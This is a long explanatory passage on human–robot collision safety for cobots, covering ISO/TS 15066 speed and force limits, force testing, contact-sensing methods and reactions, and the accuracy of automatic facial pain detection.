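A robot that can't detect which body part it might hit, or whether that part is free to move, has to obey the strictest limit. Zanella and colleagues calculated that, with no information about the person, the Franka Emika Panda, a light cobot, would have to keep to about 0.1 metres per second. If it could determine that it would hit only a free arm or torso, its average limit would be more than 1.5 metres per second. Speed matters commercially. *Preliminary investigation of the design space of geared magnetorheological actuators* (Gingras, St-Jean and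 Plante, 2025) compares the UR5e, a popular cobot with a typical tool speed of 1 metre per second, to a small conventional industrial arm that can reach 11 metres per second.

Companies mostly avoid the face limit through layout. DGUV recommends turning edges away from the operator and programming safe boundaries that keep the robot arm below head height. Where a designer can't rule out trapping, its guide accepts it only for the operator's arms and hands.

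### Why the application is collaborative and the robot is not

The moving mass of the arm is the only quantity in the formula that is a property of the robot. The payload depends on the workpiece, and the contact area depends on the gripper. The program and the furniture determine which body part is in the way and whether it can recoil. This is a good reason for the 2025 standard's rule that only an application can count as collaborative. ISO explains that part 1 of the standard treats the robot as partly completed machinery, while part 2 covers the finished machine. The introduction to part 2 contrasts a small, harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

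Zanella and colleagues add that people who believe cobots are inherently safe may not take enough precautions, which is a further reason for the change of wording. The new wording also does not limit collaborative applications to cobots. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) notes that a company could in principle build one around any type of industrial robot, if the safeguards are good enough.

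Part 1 now puts very weak robots in their own class, Class I. A robot belongs to it if its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg, its tool can't move faster than 0.25 metres per second and it can't push with more than 50 N. Class I robots may have simpler safety controls. Ferraro and colleagues report that the 50 N figure comes from the Mainz research and is below the pain-onset limits for every part of the body studied. It is also below every force limit in ISO/TS 15066, the lowest of which is 65 N. But half of the Mainz volunteers reported pain on the chewing muscle at 15 N or less.

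The 50 N figure also seems to describe clamping, according to Ferraro and colleagues' reading of the test. A collision adds the effect of the robot's momentum. Under the formula, a Class I robot at the top of its weight and speed range would hit a face with about 105 N. The company that installs such a robot still has to assess the risk.

### Simplifications that err on the safe side

DGUV describes the limits as sufficiently conservative, and some of the formula's simplifications do make robots slower than they need to be.

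The speed limit depends partly on the mass of the body part. A typical man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. That lowers the permitted speed in the forearm example from 1.43 to 1.22 metres per second. For the thigh, the specification replaces about 9.8 kg with 75 kg, the weight of a whole body, on the grounds that a standing person's leg can't recoil.

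The formula also doesn't account for the robot's reaction (Borremans, Crispel and colleagues, 2026, *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox*). A robot that senses the contact and gives way quickly enough will hit more softly than the formula predicts.

The estimate of the robot's mass also usually makes the speed limit lower than necessary. The specification uses half the moving mass plus the payload for every posture, but the mass that a person feels depends on how the arm is bent and which way it is moving. Engineers can calculate this mass from the joint angles and the masses of the links. Zanella and colleagues did this for the Panda at points 5 centimetres apart throughout its workspace, in 20 directions at each point. The specification's estimate of 5.5 kg produced lower speed limits than the detailed calculation for every body region. The limit for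 a free hand was 90% of the detailed figure, but the limit for the chest was only 57%. The difference is larger for the chest because the chest is heavier than the robot, and the lighter mass has more effect on the result. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose controlling the joints so that the arm responds to a push as a lighter arm would, which would let it move faster under the same pain limit.

Measurements for the back support the claim that the formula is cautious. Kirschner and colleagues used it to choose speeds for four cobots, assuming the person could not move, and then drove the robots into a measuring device set up to imitate a back. The formula predicted 420 N, but the measured peak forces were between 147 and 311 N.

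### Simplifications that let a robot go too fast

The most serious problem arises when a body part is trapped. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for a trapped body part but leaves the masses in the formula unchanged, as if the part could still recoil. This gives a speed limit of 0.61 metres per second for the forearm, whereas the calculation for a pinned arm gave 0.23. At 0.61 metres per second, the model predicts a peak force of about 420 N on a pinned forearm, which is 2.6 times the limit. For a pinned hand the peak would be about 640 N, against a limit of 140 N. Kirschner and colleagues read the specification differently and find no formula in it for trapping, so engineers would have to measure instead. On either reading, the ordinary formula is unsuitable where a body part could be caught.

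Even a calculation that allows for the pinned hand can underestimate the force. Kirschner and colleagues also treated the hand as immovable and chose speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 metres per second, which should have produced 280 N. When they struck the device with the robots near the centre of their working area, all four produced higher peaks, from 289 to 427 N. Farther out, the peaks were between 228 and 292 N.

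The researchers then replaced the rough mass estimate for one robot, the Franka, with the detailed one, reducing it from 5.5 kg to 2.9 kg. The permitted speed rose to 0.55 metres per second, and the peak force near the centre rose from 289 to 413 N. The more accurate mass made the result more dangerous, presumably because the overestimate had offset other errors. The formula treats the robot as a coasting mass, but a real arm may keep pushing until its controller reacts. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that engineers should not use the formula to estimate impact forces on the hand.

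The specification's estimate of effective mass can also be too low in some postures, which allows the robot to move too fast. This hardly matters for a light body part that is free to recoil. If the 12 kg robot in the forearm example had an effective mass of 24 kg, the safe speed would fall only from 1.22 to 1.18 metres per second. But if the arm were pinned, it would fall from 0.23 to 0.16 metres per second.

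Doubling the force limit for bumps also doubles the permitted speed, because speed is proportional to force. DGUV justified the doubling with publications that reported multipliers of at least two, but the Magdeburg tests found smaller ones on some body parts. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from DGUV's own institute for occupational safety, shows what the newer data would mean in practice. In its example for a robot working near hands and arms, the reading on a soft measuring device must not exceed 150 N for the arm. The doubled limits in ISO/TS 15066 are 300 N for the upper arm and 320 N for the lower arm. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because IFA adjusts its values to the stiffness of the device, but that adjustment alone can't explain a factor of two. For the back of the hand the gap is much smaller, at 250 N against 280 N.

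It is harder to tell whether the linear spring model makes the permitted speed too high or too low. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls the model a considerable simplification, since real tissue stiffens as it compresses and resists faster movement more strongly. It adds that other researchers have found the model good at estimating peak force. IFA uses two stiffnesses for each body part, one for light compression and another beyond a transition point. The permitted speed is too low if the specification's single stiffness reflects firm, deeply compressed flesh, but too high if it is an average over the whole compression, because flesh absorbs less energy before reaching the force limit than the linear model predicts.

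Finally, engineers usually apply the formula with a force limit but without the contact area. Suppose the robot in the forearm example holds a part with an edge that touches only 0.6 cm² of skin. The pressure limit for a bump on the forearm is 360 N/cm², which allows 360 × 0.6 = 216 N, so the speed has to drop from 1.22 to 0.82 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² lets the robot move twice as fast. On the forearm, however, the force limit is stricter than the pressure limit above about 0.9 cm², so a designer who followed that rule would produce twice the permitted force.

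Speed limits derived from pain limits address collisions. They are of little use during long, deliberate contact, such as when a robot guides someone's arm or shares a load with them. Repeated or prolonged loading can strain joints and muscles even if no single push exceeds a limit. Zanella and colleagues note that standards have paid little attention to this kind of contact.

### Checking an installation

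Since the formula is unreliable where it matters most, companies measure the forces before they put a robot to work. ISO/TS 15066 gave limits and calculation methods but no specific instructions for testing, as the Belgian technology centre Sirris pointed out while ISO 10218-2:2025 was in draft. The new standard adds an annex on validating applications that use power and force limiting. DGUV's guide describes the measurement procedure in detail.

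The engineer starts with a risk assessment, which lists the ways a person could plausibly touch the robot. Someone might reach in to catch a falling part, lean over to look at the work, or walk into the moving arm. The engineer then puts a measuring device where the body part would be. The device contains a force sensor on a spring whose stiffness matches the body region (75 N/mm for a hand, 40 for a lower arm, 10 for an abdomen). A pad on top imitates soft tissue, and a pressure-sensitive film or similar sensor records how the load spreads. The force sensor takes at least 1,000 readings a second because a collision is so brief.

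The robot runs into the measuring device at its programmed speed. For a trapping contact, the engineer compares any short peak at the start with the limits for bumps, and the steady force and pressure that follow with the limits for trapped body parts. For a free bump, only the peak counts. If the force is too high, the engineer lowers the robot's speed or force settings and repeats the test. If the pressure is still too high, the gripper or workpiece holder needs larger contact surfaces or padding. The test may rely only on settings that the robot's safety system enforces, because a fault or an edit could change a speed set only in the program.

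The test for bumps is much stricter than the formula. DGUV wants the device fixed in place even when the contact represents a free bump, because repeated tests give the same result only if the device is fixed. A fixed device can't recoil, so by the model's arithmetic the robot in the forearm example, moving at its permitted 1.22 metres per second, would register nearly 850 N against a limit of 320 N. Kirschner and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for a hand because they expected the forces to exceed the 500 N that their device could take. An engineer who relied on the formula for free bumps would therefore fail this test and have to slow the robot down.

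IFA's procedure is similar but uses at least two measuring devices, one stiff and one soft, because a robot may respond differently to each. The engineer reduces the robot's monitored speed and repeats the measurement until every reading is within the limits, then records the result and the speed in the risk assessment. IFA says many installations exceed the limits only because someone set the safety parameters wrongly.

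*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* reports measurements of two extreme cases, a robot moving towards the operator and a robot moving vertically so that it could trap a body part. The team set the robot to stop when the external load on any of its seven joints passed 20 newton metres, and chose its top speed from the stricter limits for trapping.

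Kirschner and colleagues needed about six attempts and about 50 minutes to measure the fastest acceptable speed for one position and one body part. They estimated that three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and someone has to repeat the work whenever the installation changes. They argue that this makes it uneconomical to move a cobot from task to task. As a shortcut, they propose maps of the measured force for each robot, position and speed, so that an engineer can start near the right speed.

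DGUV calls for new measurements after a change of program or parts, and for inspections about once a year, because worn joints and brakes can change the forces. Between those checks, the robot's safety system compares the arm's speed, position and joint loads with the stored settings and stops the arm if one of them goes out of range. Nothing in this process senses pain, so a worker whose forearm hurts at half the usual load gets the same robot speed as everyone else unless someone changes the settings.

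## How does a robot feel contact, and how fast can it react?

The speed limits in the previous section apply before the robot touches anyone. After contact, the harm depends partly on how soon the robot's sensors register the touch and what the arm does next. *Robot Collisions*, a survey by Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), splits the sensing problem into three questions: whether there was contact, where on the robot it happened, and how strong it was and in which direction. Some sensors are good enough only to detect whether there was contact.

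### Four kinds of sensor

An electric motor's torque, or turning force, rises in proportion to the current it draws, and robot controllers already measure that current. When an arm runs into something, its motors draw more current than the movement should need. In one simple industrial scheme, the controller records the motor torques during an undisturbed run of a program and raises an alarm if a later run differs from the record. This works only for movements that the robot repeats exactly. The main weakness of current sensing is that friction in the gearbox between the motor and the joint changes with load and temperature, and those changes can hide a light touch.

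Software can recover some of the lost sensitivity. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoPRE*, trained a neural network on an arm's contact-free movements to predict the torque at each joint, and treated a large enough difference from the measured torque as a contact. Their arms pushed stacks of books, and the team separately measured the force needed to slide each stack. On the inexpensive ARX L5 arm, the detector caught at least 90% of pushes at 3.5 N and above. On the arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid, it reached 90% only at 5.5 N, the strongest push in the test. Both figures are far below 65 N, the lowest force limit in ISO/TS 15066. But the arms moved at no more than 6 centimetres per second, and every contact came through the end of the arm. A continuing contact also affects the data the network uses to make its predictions, so the difference shrinks and the signal from a hand that stays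 trapped could fade.

Joint torque sensors measure the load on the arm's side of the gearbox, which removes most of the friction problem. KUKA's LBR iiwa, a cobot, has one in each of its seven joints. In *Enhancing Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Sinico, Boschetti and Neto, 2025), people drew digits with a fingertip on a plain plexiglass plate at the end of this arm. The strokes typically produced only 1 to 2 N of force, yet a program using the arm's own sensors recognised 94% of the digits. The readings shifted between touches and between arm positions, so the team had to reset the zero point continually.

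The pattern of loads across the joints also shows which part of the arm someone has touched. A push on the forearm can turn the shoulder and elbow but not the wrist joints further along, so the furthest joint along the arm that registers a load shows which link was touched. When a person blocked a moving arm with a hand in a test by Haddadin and colleagues, the second and fourth joints raised alarms but none further along did, and the program correctly picked the fourth link. If the contact is a single plain push, the program can also calculate the line along which the force acts and find where that line meets the arm's surface. With a 1 kg weight at six places near the end of the arm, the calculated position was off by 0.4 to 1.2 centimetres.

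Some pushes turn no joint and pass into the arm's structure, so joint sensors miss them. When the contact is near the base, it affects too few joints to work out the full force. Two contacts at once also make the forces harder to calculate, which matters because a hand caught between two parts of an arm touches both.

A force sensor at the wrist, between the arm and its tool, measures pushes and twists in every direction. The fingertip versions in *Slip Detection* (2018) register 6 millinewtons, the weight of about 0.6 grams. The smallest touch a wrist sensor can detect is larger, because the sensor also carries the gripper and whatever it is holding, and the controller has to subtract their weight and the force needed to accelerate them. The biggest limitation of a wrist sensor is that it covers only the tool, so it may register nothing if the robot's elbow hits someone's shoulder.

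Pressure-sensitive skin can cover the whole arm. AIRSKIN, a commercial product, is made of closed pads, each with a pressure sensor inside. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, used 11 of these pads on a Universal Robots UR10e cobot. The skin shows which pad someone has touched but not where on the pad, and it sends new readings only about 30 times a second. It also measures force poorly because some parts of a pad are more sensitive than others, so the smallest force that reaches a given air pressure threshold depends on where the person touches the pad.

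Skins with many small sensing cells can locate a touch more precisely, but they are expensive. Sinico and colleagues list durability and the difficulty of fitting them among the reasons why few commercial robots have them. Crowder, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human–Robot Interaction*, used virtual reality to estimate how fine a skin needs to be. They recorded 18 people touching a simulated humanoid with eight gestures, including taps, pokes and hits. A program's ability to tell the gestures apart improved little once cells were smaller than about 1.3 cm². The simulated cells registered only whether someone was touching them, so this figure applies to recognising gestures, not measuring pressure.

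### The momentum observer

Lifting and accelerating a robot arm usually takes far more torque than a light touch adds. A calculation called the momentum observer separates the two, and KUKA and Franka Emika have built versions of it into their arms.

Suppose a motor pushes a 4 kg block from rest along a frictionless rail with a force of 10 N. Force multiplied by time gives the change in momentum, so after 0.1 seconds the block should have a momentum of 10 × 0.1 = 1 kg m/s, or a speed of 0.25 m/s. If the sensors measure only 0.2 m/s, the actual momentum is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 kg m/s. Something must have pushed back with an average force of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 N to cause the difference.

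A robot's controller does the same for every joint, up to about a thousand times a second:

1. It calculates the arm's actual momentum from the measured joint speeds and the known masses of the links.
2. It predicts the momentum by adding up the motor torques over time, after allowing for gravity, friction and the forces that the moving links exert on one another.
3. It subtracts the prediction from the actual momentum and multiplies the difference by a constant, K, called the gain. The result, r, is the estimate of the outside torque.
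4. It adds r to the torques in the next prediction, so that old differences don't pile up.

If the model of the arm is perfect, these steps give

rate of change of r = K × (outside torque − r)

The estimate therefore approaches the true value, closing 63% of the gap in 1/K seconds, or 10 milliseconds when K is 100 per second.

Calculating the force from the arm's momentum requires only its speed. Using acceleration would be more direct, but most robots measure only joint positions, and deriving acceleration from position amplifies the noise. Haddadin and colleagues also tested an observer that tracks the arm's energy, which takes less computing. It failed to detect a strong push on an arm at rest, because a push that moves nothing transfers no energy. That would be a serious flaw if a robot had stopped with someone's hand underneath it.

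### Choosing the alarm threshold

No model of an arm is perfect, so r drifts from zero even when nobody is touching the robot. Engineers run the robot without contact, note the largest false reading and set the alarm threshold above it. Haddadin and colleagues used 5% of each joint's maximum torque on a lightweight arm and had no false alarms anywhere in its workspace. At the shoulder, this threshold was 9 newton metres, equivalent to a push of 18 N half a metre from the joint.

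A high gain makes the observer faster but lets through more noise, which requires a higher threshold. Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors*, measured this effect on a parallel robot, a machine in which several jointed legs move one platform. They set each threshold at twice the largest false reading and drove the robot into a fixed traffic cone at up to 0.8 metres per second. The table shows detection times in milliseconds.

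| Gain K (per second) | Threshold (N) | Bump on the platform | Bump on a leg's second link | Clamping in a leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 12 | 34 | 41 |
| 100 | 22 | 6 | 24 | 41 |
| 135 | 29 | 6 | 25 | 47 |
| 200 | 43 | 6 | missed | missed |
| 500 | 108 | 6 | missed | missed |

The fast, insensitive settings were no quicker on the hard bumps and missed the clamping altogether. The equation for r shows why. If a steady force F begins suddenly, the alarm comes after

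time = −(1/K) × ln(1 − threshold ÷ F)

For a force of 50 N, this gives 15 milliseconds with the settings in the first row, 6 in the second and 10 in the fourth. With those in the last row, 50 N is below the threshold and never triggers the alarm. A slower observer with a low threshold is better for a robot that might trap someone.

Adding a motion sensor can soften the trade-off. Mohammad and colleagues added one to the platform, at a total cost of under €100, and calculated the force from acceleration. At the same 29 N threshold, detection time fell from 6 to 3 milliseconds for the platform bump and from 47 to 39 milliseconds for the clamping. A threshold that rises and falls with the arm's movement can also help. In *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022), this cut the delay by an average of 14 milliseconds compared with a fixed threshold.

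Zhu and colleagues set the ARX arm's detection threshold so that no false alarms occurred in the calibration data, and the arm caught 74% of pushes. Allowing false alarms for 1% of the calibration time raised this to 96%, but on new movements it raised the time spent in false alarm from 3% to 12%. Detection also took time, with the humanoid's arm catching 21% of pushes within a tenth of a second and 82% within half a second.

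### Too late for the first peak

Even a fast alarm comes too late to soften a hard bump. Haddadin and colleagues drove a lightweight arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the arm's slightly flexible joints delayed the alarm until about 5 milliseconds after contact began. In a separate, slower test, the arm took about 200 milliseconds to stop.

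*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared robot skin pads that could trigger a stop with identical pads that only cushioned the blow. Both produced the same impact force in bumps, so the reduction in force came from the padding and not the sensing.

A quick reaction helps more with slower contacts and with the squeeze that follows an impact, but it doesn't guarantee a safe force. Rustler and colleagues measured a median of 0.22 seconds from detected contact to complete stop, and considered this acceptable because a transient contact is defined as one shorter than half a second. But a short contact can still be forceful. In 60 trapping tests at 0.4 metres per second, the peak forces averaged about 117 N after correction for a foam layer, with a standard deviation of 53 N. The average is below the 140 N limit for a trapped hand, and the team called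 the method conservative, but if the forces followed a bell curve, about a third of the impacts would have exceeded the limit.

### Stop, go limp or retreat

Stopping is the simplest reaction and the usual one in industry, but it can leave a person stuck. Suppose a gripper presses a hand against a table and the arm stops with the force at 140 N. By the spring model in the previous section, the hand is compressed by just under 2 millimetres. It stays compressed, and the force barely drops, until somebody moves the arm. Haddadin and colleagues give this as one reason to look for better reactions.

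The arm can also go limp. Its motors then support little more than its own weight, so the person can push it aside. This ends the active push, but the person needs enough strength and a free hand to move the arm.

The third option is to retreat. In the example above, moving a few millimetres would free the hand, provided that the arm moves in the right direction. To choose the direction, the robot needs to know where the contact is and whether it is a bump or a clamp. *SafePR* (2025) uses a neural network to make this distinction for a parallel robot. After a bump on the platform, the robot backs away along the line of the force. If a leg has clamped something, the robot opens that leg.

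A fourth option is to keep moving. In tests by Rustler and colleagues, a UR10e that stopped at every touch took an average of 14.5 seconds to finish a task among hanging buckets. When it instead estimated each collision force from its speed and effective mass, and stopped only if the estimate exceeded the limit for a hand, it took 8 seconds. Such a robot would keep moving through some painful contacts, because the hand limits are close to the forces at which three quarters of volunteers had already reported pain.

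### A reflex with a "pain" signal

Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann studied how people react when a robot arm pulls away from their touch (*Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, July 2026). They covered a UR10e arm with ten AIRSKIN pads and converted the pressure change in the touched pad into a "pain gain" from 0 to 1. Below 6 hectopascals, the gain was 0 and the robot did nothing. The gain rose to 1 at 20 hectopascals, which could trigger a full withdrawal. The shape of the scale came from research on human reflexes, but the team chose the pressure levels by trial and error.

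This "pain" is a signal in the robot that represents how hard someone is pressing on it. The person might be in agony or comfortable at any value of the signal. The researchers write that their levels don't correspond to human pain thresholds.

One study compared three reflexes in a robot arm. In the uniform reflex, the arm folded by the same fixed amount wherever the person touched it. The second reflex copied the human arm, so the joints that moved depended on the place and strength of the touch. In the third, the arm moved the touched pad directly away from the contact. Fifteen people aged 20 to 51 tried all three in varying order. While the robot traced a figure of eight, they used one finger to press whichever pad turned red.

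Participants found the uniform reflex the most likeable and the most human-like, and it won by seven votes as the safest-feeling. Many said they could predict it after a few touches. The reflex modelled on humans did not lead on any measure. Moving directly away won by one vote as the most appropriate response to touch, although some participants found it abrupt. The three scored almost the same on a standard questionnaire about perceived safety.

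The study was small, and the participants started every contact themselves with a free finger. It shows what people like in a reflex but doesn't test whether the reflex protects them. The two can conflict, because in some arm positions the uniform reflex could move the touched surface towards the person, which would press harder on a trapped hand. Only the third reflex always moved the surface away, so it is the better starting point for safety, perhaps with a smoother movement.

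### Contact over a whole humanoid

Estimating contact without touch-sensitive skin is harder for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to a table. The floor also pushes on its feet, and its whole body sways, so many different touches can produce nearly the same joint readings. *SixthSense* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) trained a generative model on 90,000 simulated episodes, each with one contact. The model uses one second of joint and motion data to estimate which of 30 body parts is in contact and with what force.

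The team then pressed on a standing Unitree G1 through a force sensor. After fine-tuning on 24 recordings of these presses, the model detected 87% of the contacts in the other 288 and raised false alarms in 0.7% of the contact-free data. For the contacts it detected, it identified the right body part 67% of the time, and its estimate of the average force was off by about 4.6 N. A simpler network detected 91% of the contacts but raised false alarms in 8% of the contact-free data.

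The model can also show when a contact's location is ambiguous. For one touch on the left elbow of a walking robot, 200 repeated estimates put it at the elbow 58% of the time, at the shoulder 37% and at the wrist 5%. A cautious controller could use this spread, which a single estimate would hide, to choose a retreat that suits all three locations.

The model is too slow to soften an impact. It produces a new estimate ten times a second, and each takes about 50 milliseconds to compute. Its force estimates come about half a second late, after a brief bump is over. The researchers measured real forces only on a standing robot, and they trained the model on single contacts, so its performance when a humanoid holds someone with both arms is unknown.

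### What an exact force reading leaves out

Even if these problems were solved and a sensor showed that a gripper was pressing on the pad of someone's index finger with exactly 60 N, the reading wouldn't show whether it hurt, because only about half of the Mainz volunteers had reported pain there by that force. In practice, a force reading also doesn't identify the body part or the area of contact, and the person may have grasped the gripper on purpose. The robot needs information from the person to find out whether the contact hurts.

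## Can a robot see pain in a face?

A camera can watch someone's face without touching them, and most research on automatic pain detection uses video, as Gkikas, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReFace*. In laboratory tests, the best current programs tell strong pain from no pain about three times out of four, but they are much worse at judging how strong the pain is. The laboratory volunteers also face the camera, which someone held by a robot may not do.

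### Scoring a face

Psychologists describe expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks them into numbered movements of particular muscles, called facial action units. Action unit 4 lowers the brow, and action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile. A trained coder goes through a video frame by frame and rates most units from 0 (absent) to 5 (as strong as possible).

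The standard pain score, by Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon, adds up the units that tend to appear when people are in pain. Dai, Broekens and Truong (2019) give the formula in *Real-time pain detection in facial expressions for health robotics*:

pain score = brow lowering + the stronger of (cheek raising, lid tightening) + the stronger of (nose wrinkling, upper-lip raising) + eye closure

Eye closure counts only as 0 or 1, so the score runs from 0 to 16. Suppose a therapist lifts a patient's sore arm, and a coder rates the patient's brow lowering at 3, cheek raising at 2, lid tightening at 4, nose wrinkling at 0 and lip raising at 1, with the eyes shut. The score is 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9. The cheek rating adds nothing because the lid rating is higher.

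People also make these movements when nothing hurts. A worker squinting at a tiny screw might score 2 for a lowered brow and 2 for tightened lids, for a total of 4. Dai and colleagues counted any score of 3 or more as pain when they trained their detectors.

The face score also tracks people's own reports of pain only loosely. *ReMiX-MAE* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.36 to 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the score accounts for only about 13% of the variation in reported pain. In the paper's own recordings of patients at a pain clinic, the correlation was about −0.07, which is effectively none.

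### Shoulder patients and heated arms

Two video collections shaped the field. The older one, the UNBC-McMaster archive, shows 25 people with shoulder pain doing movement tests. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025) describes tests in which patients moved the sore arm themselves as far as they could bear, and others in which a physiotherapist moved it for them. The second kind is close to what a rehabilitation robot does. The archive has 200 videos with 48,398 frames, each with a pain score, but 83% of the scores are zero. A program trained on all the frames could be right about most of them without ever detecting pain.

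For the other collection, BioVid, researchers heated the right arms of 87 healthy volunteers in a laboratory. They first measured the temperatures at which each person began to feel pain and could no longer tolerate it. These became the weakest and strongest of four pain levels, with the other two spaced evenly between them. Each volunteer contributed 20 clips at each level and 20 without pain, all five and a half seconds long.

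BioVid's labels are based on the heat applied, not the facial expression, so a volunteer who sits through the strongest level with a blank face is still labelled as being in pain. *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025) notes that earlier work found little facial activity at the lower levels, which is why researchers usually compare only the strongest level with no pain. They often cut the first two seconds of clips from the strongest level because faces typically don't react that early.

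Both findings make it harder for a robot to rely on the face to detect pain. The force limits for cobots are meant to keep contact near the point where pain begins, and at that level the face may show nothing. A two-second delay is also long when a hand is trapped. Part of the delay may be the time the skin takes to heat up, so a sudden pinch might show sooner.

### From video to a pain level

Most detectors first find the face in each frame, crop it and shrink it to a standard size. Some then estimate the action units and pass the estimates to a simpler program that classifies them as pain or not. This makes the result easier to check, but errors in the estimates carry over into it. Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested their own action unit detector for *OpenAHBU*, a free toolkit for analysing faces. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most cases and raises few false alarms,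 was 67 and 74 out of 100 on two sets of laboratory video, but 53 on clips from YouTube.

Other detectors learn directly from the images, without using action units. Gkikas and colleagues trained theirs on AI4Pain, a set of recordings of 65 volunteers who received electrical stimulation on the forearm and hand. The program takes every tenth frame of a ten-second video, cuts the face into quarters and feeds them together into a neural network, which outputs "no pain", "low pain" or "high pain". Training adjusts the network's settings step by step to bring these answers closer to the correct labels.

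The program's learning depends heavily on its examples, as Dai and colleagues found repeatedly. Their first detector used six action units and was 85% accurate on the shoulder videos. When they tried it live on a laptop camera, it classed every moving face as being in pain. Nearly all the pain-free faces in the archive were still, so the detector had learned to detect movement.

They then trained a neural network on the shoulder patients' pain faces mixed with photographs of other emotions. It scored about 97%, but when the researchers acted out pain in live tests, it classed every face as painless with 90% confidence. They concluded that it had learned how 25 particular people look when they are in pain. An action unit detector trained on a similar mixture did recognise the acted pain.

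A fair test therefore has to use people the program has never seen. Researchers often train on everyone except one person, test on that person, and repeat this until each person has had a turn. Older results need checking for this. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Diagnostic Processes and Comprehensive Multimodal Models in Pain Medicine* (Cascella, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) lists accuracies of 89% and 95% for shoulder pain. Figures like these mean little for a robot unless the people in the test were new to the program.

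### Pain or none

The easiest task is to tell the strongest heat from no heat, which a guess would get right half the time. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, a review, reports 73.2% for a 2022 detector by Patania and colleagues, tested on one person at a time, each left out of training. Wu and colleagues reached 76.4% on clips they had held back from training, and the best competing detector they list reached 77.1%. The tests differed, but progress since 2022 looks slow. On a smaller set of recordings, in which 20 volunteers received electrical stimulation, Wu and colleagues reached only 59.8%.

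On the shoulder videos, researchers usually test whether a program can pick out frames with a pain score of at least 1. *Pain in 3D* (2025) compares several detectors on patients who were not in their training data. Given a frame with visible pain and one without, the detectors score the painful one higher 84% to 93% of the time. But the F1 scores of two recent video detectors were only 0.55 and 0.59 out of 1. If a detector with an F1 of 0.59 missed painful frames as often as it raised false alarms, it would miss about four in ten painful frames, and about four in ten of its alarms would be false. These tests measure whether a program can detect the expression of pain, not whether the patient is in pain.

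The largest hospital test that Cascella and colleagues describe used 2,810 facial expressions from 1,189 surgical patients. The program detected 89.7% of the cases of pain. A detector can reach a high detection rate by raising many false alarms, so this result may not be as much better than the laboratory results as it sounds.

False alarms add up quickly during contact with a robot. Suppose a detector is right 76% of the time and its errors split evenly between false alarms and misses. A 20-minute exercise contains about 218 5.5-second clips. Even if nothing hurt, the detector would raise an alarm in about 52 of them, or one every 23 seconds.

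### How much pain

A robot that stretches a stiff joint needs to estimate the level of pain, because some pain is part of the treatment. The table compares recent results on people the detector was not trained on with the result of picking a level at random.

| Test | Levels | Correct | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gkikas and colleagues, 12 volunteers, electrical stimulation | 3 | 56.0% | 33% |
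| Bi and colleagues, pain clinic patients | 3 | 39.8% | 33% |
| Bi and colleagues, pain clinic patients | 5 | 25.5% | 20% |
| Bi and colleagues, trained on clinic patients, tested on the shoulder videos | 5 | 28.0% | 20% |

Gkikas and colleagues' 56% was the highest among the methods they compared on the AI4Pain test, including some that also measured brain activity. But the same design scored 45% on the 12 other volunteers the team had used to choose between versions, so the result depends a lot on who is tested. The recordings also have no official demographic data, so the team could not check whether the program worked worse for some groups, such as older people.

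The clinic results are more relevant to a care robot. Bi and colleagues used a smartphone to film 36 patients with chronic pain before and after injections, and the patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 straight afterwards. When the program sorted the videos into three pain levels, it was right for 45% of them. Always answering "6 to 10" would have been right for 44%. The team had also removed eight recordings in which the face score and the patient's rating differed extremely, which probably made the task easier.

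Detecting a change in one person's pain may be more realistic than grading its level. Bi and colleagues also used their program to detect whether a patient's pain had dropped by at least three points between two videos, and it was right in two thirds of cases. They call this exploratory, but it is encouraging for robots, which can compare a person's face before and during a push.

### New settings and new kinds of model

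Detectors lose much of their accuracy outside the setting they were trained in. When Bi and colleagues took a detector that worked on the heat videos and retrained only its final stage on their clinic patients, it did barely better than chance.

Dai and colleagues had found the same problem in 2019, when they ran their best detector on 20 of the heat volunteers. When one frame of detected pain was enough to raise the alarm, the detector caught 57% of the strongest-pain clips but raised false alarms in 42% of the pain-free ones. Requiring five such frames in a row reduced false alarms to 28%, but the detector then caught only 39% of the strongest-pain clips. One cause was that many of the heat volunteers kept their eyes closed for most of the session, whereas the shoulder patients mostly closed theirs to blink or because it hurt.

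Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, might cope better with unfamiliar settings because their training material is much broader. No published study appears to have tested them on faces in pain, so the nearest evidence comes from tests on emotions. In one benchmark, models rated 40 emotion categories in AI-generated images of faces and did not reliably do better than guessing. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) disputes this, arguing that reading the ratings from the models' written answers understates their ability. The human experts in the benchmark also agreed little with one another on most categories.

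Video may be harder for these models than still images. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that they were insensitive to the order of frames and did worse when given more frames, even though very brief expressions can only be caught with more frames. They also tended to mistake rare emotions for common ones. These weaknesses would matter for detecting a wince, which is brief and absent from most photographs.

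### Faces during contact with a robot

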